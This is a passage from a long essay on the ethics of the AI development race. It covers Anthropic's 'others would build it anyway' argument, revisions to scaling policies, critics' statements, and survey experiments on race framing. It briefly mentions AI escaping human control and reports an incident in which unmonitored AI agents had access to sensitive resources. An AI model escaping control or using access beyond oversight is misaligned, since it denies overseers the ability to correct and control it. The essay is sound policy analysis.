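Han, Pereira and colleagues used this method in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). Developers in their model could follow safety precautions or skip them to go faster, at the risk of a setback or a penalty. When the prize could be reached soon, developers who skipped them tended to win. Whether regulation helped depended on the risk. If skipping precautions was very dangerous, careless developers suffered so many setbacks that caution spread without rules. If the danger was small, the benefits of speed outweighed the accidents, and rules did more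 harm than good. Regulation helped at intermediate levels of risk, where carelessness spread although everyone would have been better off with caution.

When the prize was far away, encouraging developers to take more risks even benefited society under some conditions. A rule that suits the last months before a breakthrough may therefore work badly over ten years of ordinary competition.

These results may not fully apply to superintelligence. Caution spreads in a very dangerous race because careless developers fail and others learn from their failures. If the first disaster killed everyone, nobody could learn from it, so a regulator would have to act without waiting for such evidence.

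## Anthropic and the argument that others would build it anyway

A government can slow AI companies down by law, but a company that fears the technology can more simply choose not to build it. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, warns that AI could escape human control, yet it builds some of the most capable systems in the world. Its leaders say that other companies would build such systems anyway, and that having a careful company among them makes everyone safer.

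### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls asking himself early in his career whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the chance of disaster depends on which safeguards developers use, how carefully they train a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He argues that because many companies and countries can build powerful AI, how they build it matters a great deal.

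Amodei hoped that a careful company could make its competitors' systems safer as well as its own through a "Race to the Top", his term for competition that raises safety standards. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract good staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

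He denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that a race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He now wants the whole industry to slow down, though he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

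### George and the keener chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams published an example that resembles Anthropic's position. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes this research. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

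Anyone who judges actions only by their results has to conclude that George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams disagreed, arguing that each of us is responsible for our own actions in a way that we are not for other people's. George cannot keep his integrity under a theory that requires him to set aside his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans make that useful.

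This objection is weaker against Amodei, who is convinced that careful people *should* build AI. Williams also didn't think that people must always refuse to do something terrible. In his companion example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free the other nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it. But Jim knows that shooting one villager will save the rest, whereas a company that builds dangerous AI to make the industry safer can only hope to succeed.

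The older chemist's argument also depends on George being slow. George does some good in the laboratory because he works with less zeal than the other man would. Anthropic cannot do the same and stay at the frontier, because staying there requires developing AI about as fast as its keenest rivals. It would have to do good by making the work safer instead.

George would also be filling a vacancy, so the keener chemist would have to work elsewhere. Anthropic's founders left one laboratory and started another that now competes with it. Some of the money, chips and researchers Anthropic uses would otherwise have gone to its rivals, so it partly replaces them, but it has also added a competitor to the race.

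### Glover on making no difference

In a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind, including a scientist's excuse for doing weapons research. Glover was more willing than Williams to judge actions by their results. If an equally able person really would do the same work, and nothing else depended on the choice, the results would give the scientist no reason to refuse. But a refusal can have side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse, and people often claim to make no difference when they make a small one.

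Glover imagined a hundred hungry bandits who come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers end up just as hungry, but each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, because no villager can notice the loss of a single bean. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

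The same mistake is easy to make about AI risk. Suppose four companies each create an independent 3 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 11.5 percent, and a fifth such company raises it to about 14.1 percent. The fifth company can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the others, but it has added 2.6 points, nearly the 3 points it would have added as the only company. It could defend itself with the replaceability argument only if somebody else would have added those points in its place.

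### Three claims about taking part

People discussing whether a careful company should join the race often mix up three claims that each need different evidence: that refusing would change nothing, that joining improves things, and that joining speeds everyone up.

To show that refusing to build AI would change nothing, a company would need evidence that its rivals would have reached the same capabilities just as soon without it. They might, for example, have made the same discoveries independently or bought the chips it uses. Anthropic's complaints that Chinese companies copy its models are evidence against this claim. If those companies learned much from the copying, they would have learned less without Anthropic, unless they could have copied another company just as well.

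The first claim also fits badly with the second, since it is hard to see how Anthropic's example could be raising the whole industry's standards if nobody would notice its absence. Amodei avoids this problem by arguing that the company makes a difference, but he then needs evidence that the difference is good.

Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy it first published in September 2023. Some companies also introduced filters against bioweapons requests that resemble Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks. It's hard to know how much of this Anthropic caused. The British government was also asking companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit that November, so some might have published them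 anyway.

Later evidence is mixed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. A race to the top should produce results like this, with a competitor overtaking the company that set the example. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall, but xAI's fall from fourth to seventh accounts for one of those two places. Three companies received failing grades, and one of them, Mistral, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards.

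Companies can also copy each other in loosening their restrictions, not only in tightening them. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, though not everyone regards military work as a decline in standards.

The most useful evidence for a race to the top would be a rival adopting a safeguard that was expensive or caused a long delay. Filters for dangerous biology questions are fairly cheap, and Anthropic says that it could introduce its own "at reasonable costs". The spread of these filters therefore does not show that competitors would also copy a six-month delay.

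Evidence that Anthropic sped everyone up would be in companies' release schedules and internal discussions, which could show, for example, whether OpenAI brought a launch forward or shortened its tests because of an Anthropic model. Outsiders can rarely find this out, but some employees have described the pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that both were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. These statements are good evidence that the companies feel pressure from each other, but weaker evidence of how much slower AI would have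 advanced without Anthropic.

A company can improve safety standards and still increase the danger overall. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent without Anthropic. Anthropic's example cuts this by a quarter, to 15 percent, but the added competition leaves less time to prepare, which adds 3 percentage points. The total is then 18 percent, so Anthropic has done some good. If the lost time added 6 points instead, the total would be 21 percent, and the world would have been better off without the company. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

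The calculation also bears on whether Anthropic needs to lead. Amodei concedes that a race to the top still works to some extent from behind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses this concession against him. It argues that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself, when it could set an example from second place. In the example above, suppose a company in second place would cut the danger by only a fifth, to 16 percent, but add just 1 percentage point by speeding up its rivals. The result would be 17 percent, lower than the 18 percent from leading. Evidence that Anthropic's influence is good is therefore not enough to justify trying to be first.

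### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy divided safeguards into levels and matched them to what the company's models could do. PC Gamer quotes its central promise "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter. For example, developers of AI that could automate AI research should make a strong argument that the AI won't cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

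Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME more bluntly, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

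In a post announcing the change, Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. It was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And some safeguards might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which considers it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

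That last reason seems to me to support the old promise. The pause was meant for when safeguards were not ready, and if nobody can yet secure a certain kind of model, that includes rivals. A company may still find that it cannot wait, but the difficulty of making a system safe is a strange reason to drop a promise not to build it until it is safe. According to Semafor, a board member defended the new policy as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them.

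A better defence is that keeping a promise can sometimes hurt the people it was meant to protect. If a pause would leave the field to careless developers and make a catastrophe more likely, the public would have little reason to want it. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise its policy. But it acted on a forecast. Employees, customers and lawmakers may have trusted the company because of the promise, and they are entitled to expect good evidence that circumstances have changed.

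### What replaced it

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment in version 3.0 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
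| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the middle row, Anthropic promises to be careful if everyone else is, which is a sensible response to an assurance problem. But one careless or secretive competitor would release it from this promise. No row requires a delay when the race is close and a rival has weak safeguards, although that is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

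The new policy does require Anthropic to explain itself more. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It must also have outside experts review any Risk Report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

Anthropic also set rules for using the replaceability argument. If it judges that the risk from the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because other companies' systems would be dangerous anyway, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. The report must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits its work brings, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit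 Trust, must approve the report.

These rules are good because they turn a vague appeal to competitors into claims that others can check. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the August 2026 report, which includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier. The commentary also covers an incident in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources, so the report contained evidence of how careful the company is as well as arguments for its work. But Anthropic's executives still decide whether the benefits justify the risks, and the company profits if they decide that they do.

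In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who followed the change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic cannot. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" and had always paid too little attention to the harm its existing products could do.

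The effect on other companies may matter more than the broken promise. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which gives companies more reason to weaken their commitments. If Anthropic's example led rivals to adopt safety policies in 2023, it could also make it easier for them to relax those policies in 2026.

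### OpenAI's promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that the commitment might typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

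In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about less careful rivals to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the level of danger has changed, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

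The charter and the clause are compatible, since a company could help a good rival and also relax its rules because of a bad one. But the promise to help is much harder to trigger. OpenAI has to decide that a competitor is safe and shares its values, and companies in a race seldom think that of each other. The clause on safeguards requires only one careless competitor. Its conditions limit the damage, but staying safer than a careless rival is a low standard, and if each company considers only its own small addition, the overall risk may hardly seem to change.

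Both texts were still in effect at the end of 2025, but they may have changed since, because companies often revise such documents. Anthropic, for example, had issued three more versions of its own policy by the end of May 2026.

### When every company reasons this way

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, object to the reasoning itself. They imagine a company, OpenMind, that creates Emma, a detailed computer emulation of a human brain, and mistreats her while making her safe and useful. OpenMind says that treating her well would cause delays, allowing less ethical competitors to capture the market and treat such beings worse.

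Bradley and Saad call this argument "perversely self-fulfilling" because companies that accept it hurry, which gives the others a reason to hurry too. If every company rejected it, the competition would ease and the argument would lose its force. They think a leading company like OpenMind also has "a special burden" to avoid contributing to a dangerous race. Their example concerns harm to an artificial mind rather than danger to the public, but a company could use the same reasoning to justify either.

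Bradley and Saad concede that the argument's circularity may not be enough to refute it. OpenMind controls only its own conduct. If the other companies have already accepted the argument, OpenMind is in a prisoner's dilemma and would lose by holding back, even though everybody would be better off if they all rejected the argument.

The objection is much stronger if OpenMind's behaviour affects what the others do. Suppose three companies would each wait for a safety test if they thought the other two would wait. One of them announces that it will skip the test because the others can't be trusted. The other two now have good reason to skip it too, and the announcement turns out to be correct. The first company can't use the race as an excuse, because it started the race.

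Bradley and Saad say little about why the leader should have a special burden, but there are at least two good reasons. A leader can usually run another test without falling behind, whereas a company in third place that did the same might lose its chance to compete. Rivals also watch the leader to decide how fast they need to go. The burden is smaller if the lead is very small or if the others would not slow down even if the leader did.

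Anthropic accepts part of this burden by promising to delay if it is clearly ahead, but the promise ends when it believes it no longer has a significant lead. Delaying uses up that lead, so Anthropic could stop being careful just as its rivals catch up and the race becomes more dangerous.

The philosopher's question about George doesn't include a duty to change the laboratory, perhaps because George has no power to do so, whereas Anthropic has a great deal of power to change its circumstances. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) doesn't offer a confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than the competition, but argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater one to do everything they can "to *change the circumstances*". A company that says it builds superintelligence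 only because others will should therefore work hard for rules that would stop the others, and accept the same rules itself.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

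Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. Such a broad coalition is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but its members can't all object for the same reason.

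The Center for AI Safety's main charges were that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, that it dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

The charge about investors shows that Anthropic has a conflict of interest, though not that it is lying, since a technology can be both profitable and dangerous. Shareholders have paid for growth, so they may well object to a delay, even one that the company's own reasoning requires.

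The charge about the pause is accurate, but the claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is exaggerated, since the company published the new policy with a long explanation. However, the post announcing the policy never mentions a pause, so a reader could finish it without realizing that Anthropic had dropped that commitment.

Amodei had faced a similar challenge on lobbying in October, after somebody leaked a draft law that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) recounts that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust the company. Amodei replied that its strategy had always been a race to the top. In his November essay, he adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead"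 for its mission. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

Singling out Anthropic may also seem unfair, since its rivals are racing too. The statement's organizers answer that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to pursue its commercial and political aims. This is a good reason to hold the company to its own words, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. If companies get more criticism for warning about a risk than for ignoring it, they may stop warning people.

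### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, addressed the employees instead. In an open letter on 8 October 2026 in *Bengio*, he told researchers who truly prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that his wish to continue the work he loved had once led him to convince himself that catastrophic risks were remote.

Bengio rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China. He also rejects each American company's claim that only it would use such AI morally. He thinks no country or company is prepared to build it safely. In his view, safety teams aren't doing enough to slow the race, and their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release.

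He quotes Coxon's account of why colleagues stayed at Anthropic. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. This is how one employee might use the replaceability argument, and it sounds much like the reasons scientists stayed at Los Alamos after Germany was defeated.

Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay at the company, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. A researcher there can find a dangerous flaw in a model before release, when people outside may not know the model exists. If the most worried people all left, those who remained might be less careful, like the more eager chemist who would have taken George's job. Amodei answers the wider argument by saying that stopping would leave powerful AI to others.

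Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that follows human safety instructions, and the letter asks researchers to join efforts like it. LawZero has no shareholders, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Whether a researcher would do more good there depends on what they do now. Someone who can stop a release, or whose warnings managers act on, has more reason to stay than someone who makes models more capable or whose warnings are regularly ignored.

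Researchers can also leave for work that puts pressure on every company. Benton planned to join METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems. A good evaluator can find problems at several companies, although it depends on them for access.

Amodei's story about job candidates suggests that employees have more power than the fatalists believe. If rivals change their practices when a few candidates explain why they chose Anthropic, then Anthropic should also notice when researchers explain why they are leaving. A single resignation may achieve little, and the company may fill the post within weeks. But if fifty researchers agreed to leave unless the company restored its commitment to pause, replacing them all would be much harder.

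## What surveys and experiments show about the public

Politicians and companies that describe AI development as a race usually want to persuade the public as well as each other. If the description works, people who hear it should be more willing to accept risks than people who hear the same facts without it. A simple experiment could test this, but nobody seems to have published one about AI. Researchers have run similar experiments, and pollsters have asked Americans how much they want their country to lead in AI and what they would give up for that lead.

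### The Zhang and Dafoe experiment

The best-known early test comes from a survey of Americans that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in 2018 and published in January 2019. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford, describes the experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 of them to match the adult population in gender, age, race and education. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, so they could not search the data afterwards for a striking result.

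Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for weapons, surveillance, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read nothing else. The others, in groups of about 500, each read one further message:

- **Nationalism:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a national security official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
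- **War risks:** Both countries may rush to deploy military AI that they cannot fully understand or control, which could lead to a catastrophe involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk calls national competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** The same warning, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization and also thought that researchers could use it for good.

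People then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant losing some American advantages. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each.

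| Message | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 49.4 | 48.5 |
| Nationalism | 47.8 | 45.9 |
| War risks | 46.1 | 50.3 |
| Common humanity | 49.7 | 51.2 |

Only the war-risks message had a statistically significant effect, and only on the first statement. According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, the share who agreed with military investment fell by about 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. GovAI reports that the message reduced agreement "by 27%", which could be misread as a quarter of supporters changing their minds. The figure matches the fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45. The percentage change in an average score depends on where zero falls on the scale. If Zhang and Dafoe had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5 percent.

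The effect itself is also open to some doubt. People in the common-humanity group read the same warning about uncontrollable weapons, yet they supported military investment about as much as the control group did. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, or Hawking's optimism may have offset the warning. The difference may also be due to chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and if no message had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would be significant at the usual 5 percent level is about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶, treating the six as independent).

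The nationalism message, which is the closest to what politicians say about China, had no measurable effect. Perhaps people had heard similar messages too often for one more paragraph to affect them.

Zhang and Dafoe's experiment cannot compare the race frame with its absence, because the control group also read that an arms race was beginning. That opening may have raised support for military AI, or it may have had no effect. Both statements that respondents rated also mentioned an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe therefore tested whether a further argument changes people's minds after they have heard the description. To test the description itself, they would have needed another group that read about the same spending without the words "arms race", and neutral statements for everyone to rate.

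People who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China, with a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers. Among people who read the war-risks message, the correlation was −0.12, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*, so they were slightly more inclined to see the policies as alternatives.

### Hearing that others are building the weapons

More recent experiments vary what people hear about other countries. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that people supported lethal autonomous weapons more when they learned that rivals or allies were already developing them, but their support for global cooperation to limit such weapons did not change. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports on a poll that year by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. In the poll, 48 percent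 of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinion shifted when they were asked to suppose that another country was working on them.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz found much the same in earlier research. He said in a lecture that people's moral qualms about autonomous weapons "go away" when they hear that America's adversaries already have the technology (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News).

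The result about allies is the most interesting for the ethics of racing, because an ally's weapons, unlike a rival's, are not a reason to want a defence against them. People may have taken the allies' interest as a sign that the weapons work, or that respectable countries consider them acceptable. If so, part of the effect comes from the thought that everyone is doing it, which is a much weaker moral reason than self-defence.

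The kind of enemy may matter less than is often assumed. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Telling people about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect on their support for autonomous weapons in all four countries. Whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

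None of these experiments isolates the effect of describing AI development as a race, because they gave people new facts or asked them to suppose some. Someone who learns that a hostile country is building a weapon may be right to reconsider their objections to building one. The experiments do show why it matters whether such claims are true, because an official who wrongly announces a rival's weapons programme can apparently win support for a matching one, even from people who had moral objections to it.

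### "War" and "race" as words

The closest test of race wording concerns climate change. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) had people read a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. One version described a war against climate change, another described a race against it, and a third called it an issue. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, 3,000 Americans took part online, and the articles differed only in their metaphors. For example, the country would "combat" excessive energy use in the war version and "go after" it in the race version.

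People who read the war version saw more urgency and risk than those who read the race version, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. Those who read the neutral version tended to fall in between, so the race metaphor, if anything, made people less alarmed than plain language did. Flusberg and colleagues suggest that war brings to mind death, struggle and the consequences of defeat.

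The climate change experiment does not show that calling AI development a race calms people down. In a race against climate change everybody is on the same side, but in the AI race the opponent is another country or company, and the thing people are hurrying to build may itself be the danger. Greater urgency about climate change means more support for reducing a risk, whereas greater urgency about AI could mean support for safety rules or for scrapping them. The experiment also did not test the phrase "arms race", which combines the race and war metaphors. The lesson that applies best to AI is that "race" and "arms race" may have quite different effects, so researchers should test them separately.

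The effects of wording are also likely to be small. *Thinking about the future* (2017), a companion experiment by the same psychologists with 2,362 people, compared language about "racing" and "inching" towards a solution to climate change. The speed of the language made no overall difference to how serious people thought climate change was. Describing the disaster as coming towards us, rather than us as moving towards it, made it seem more serious, but only by about 0.07 of a standard deviation. People's existing beliefs about global warming mattered far more. The participants came from a website that pays people for small tasks, and their average age was 35, so they were not a cross-section of the country.

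*The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) found that war metaphors alarmed Republicans but made Democrats more likely to act. Frightening an audience therefore does not necessarily change what it will support.

Framing can affect opinion about AI, at least in the short run. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that Americans supported AI more after reading about it as social progress than as a Pandora's box. Those frames present AI as either good or bad, though, while a race frame can fit either view.

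### Three polls on American leadership

Polls seem to disagree about how much Americans care about winning. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports "a resounding yes" on whether the public shares the AI Action Plan's view that AI is a "must-win" contest. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that fewer than half of Americans consider leadership very important. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a Change Research poll in which most voters said they would risk the lead to get stricter rules.

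| Poll | How it asked | Main result | Who was behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 people | Rate the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10 | 72% chose 6 or more | RAND, using its own income and donors' gifts |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | Choose one of five answers, from "extremely" to "not at all" important | 43% chose "extremely" or "very" | Pew, as part of its own research |
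| Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead | A majority chose stricter rules | Change Research, which names no client |

The gap between RAND's and Pew's figures comes largely from which answers each counted. RAND counted everyone above the middle of the scale, including people who chose 6. Pew's headline figure of 43 percent leaves out the 34 percent who answered "somewhat important", according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). Including them raises Pew's figure to 77 percent, slightly higher than RAND's. If RAND had counted only people who chose 9 or 10, its figure would have been 44 percent, almost the same as Pew's headline figure.

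A difference remains at the top of the scales, where 37 percent of RAND's respondents chose 10 and only 22 percent of Pew's said leadership was extremely important. RAND defined a 10 as "critical to U.S. national interest", which may have appealed to people who care about national security in general. People may also have come to see leadership as less important in the year between the polls. Question order probably doesn't explain the difference, since Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether China or the United States was more advanced just before asking about leadership, and a reminder of China would likely make leading seem more important.

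Neither of RAND's questions asked what people would give up for AI leadership. Someone can give AI leadership, clean water and cheap housing a 10 each without choosing among them. The results therefore show that most Americans would like the country to lead, but not that they think it must win at the expense of other things.

Change Research did ask about a trade-off, and its results are compatible with the other two. In March 2025, it found that most voters supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress, but most also preferred stricter rules even if those made American companies less competitive. Both majorities can exist without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 25 want only to keep the lead, 25 want only stricter rules, and 50 want both. A poll about the lead alone will find 75 percent in favour. If the pollster then makes everyone choose, and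 35 of the 50 put rules first, the rules win by 60 to 40.

The forced-choice question rested on the assumption that stricter rules might cause the country to lose its lead, which critics of the race argument dispute. Voters who doubt this can choose the rules without expecting to lose anything, so the result may overstate how much people would sacrifice. Support also depends on what the rules are, since few people would give up the lead for badly designed ones. Swartz's article gives no exact percentages, so readers cannot tell how large the majority was.

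Other polls had similar results, though some of their sponsors had a stake in the outcome. TIME reported a 2024 poll in which a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing ahead without domestic rules in order to compete with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey commissioned in March 2026 by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. In that survey, copyright protection and limits on AI were more popular than leading China in technology. A sponsor with a stake in the outcome can influence the published results without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and which answers to publish.

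Views also differ widely between groups. Pew found that 56 percent of people aged 65 and over, but only 26 percent of those under 30, thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. The figures were 54 percent for Republicans and 34 percent for Democrats. RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that the worry is about China in general rather than about AI.

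### Safety and innovation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected people's choices without asking them directly about their priorities.

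Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation (roughly 56 percent of the time against 44). These figures understate the preference somewhat, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of the pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but only about a quarter as strongly.

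The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to be statistically significant. Political ideology made little difference, but people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly. If officials and executives resemble this group, they may underestimate how much caution the public wants.

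These proposals mentioned no rival, so the results show what people prefer when they haven't been told that their country could lose a lead by being cautious. The section on warfare came closest to such a warning, saying that AI could bring advantages on the battlefield as well as risks. People still preferred safety about as strongly as they did for AI at work or in policing. But the section mentioned no threat from a named enemy, and the experiments on autonomous weapons suggest that such a threat might well have changed some answers.

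### What a majority can settle

Governments that ask people to accept weaker protection for the sake of a race need some kind of consent, and polls are evidence of whether they have it. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and obey rules that match their preferences, and that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and industry, matches public preferences least, even among Americans. This is a good argument against a politician who claims that the public demands a race, but it doesn't show that the public is right, since a popular rule can still be useless or unfair.

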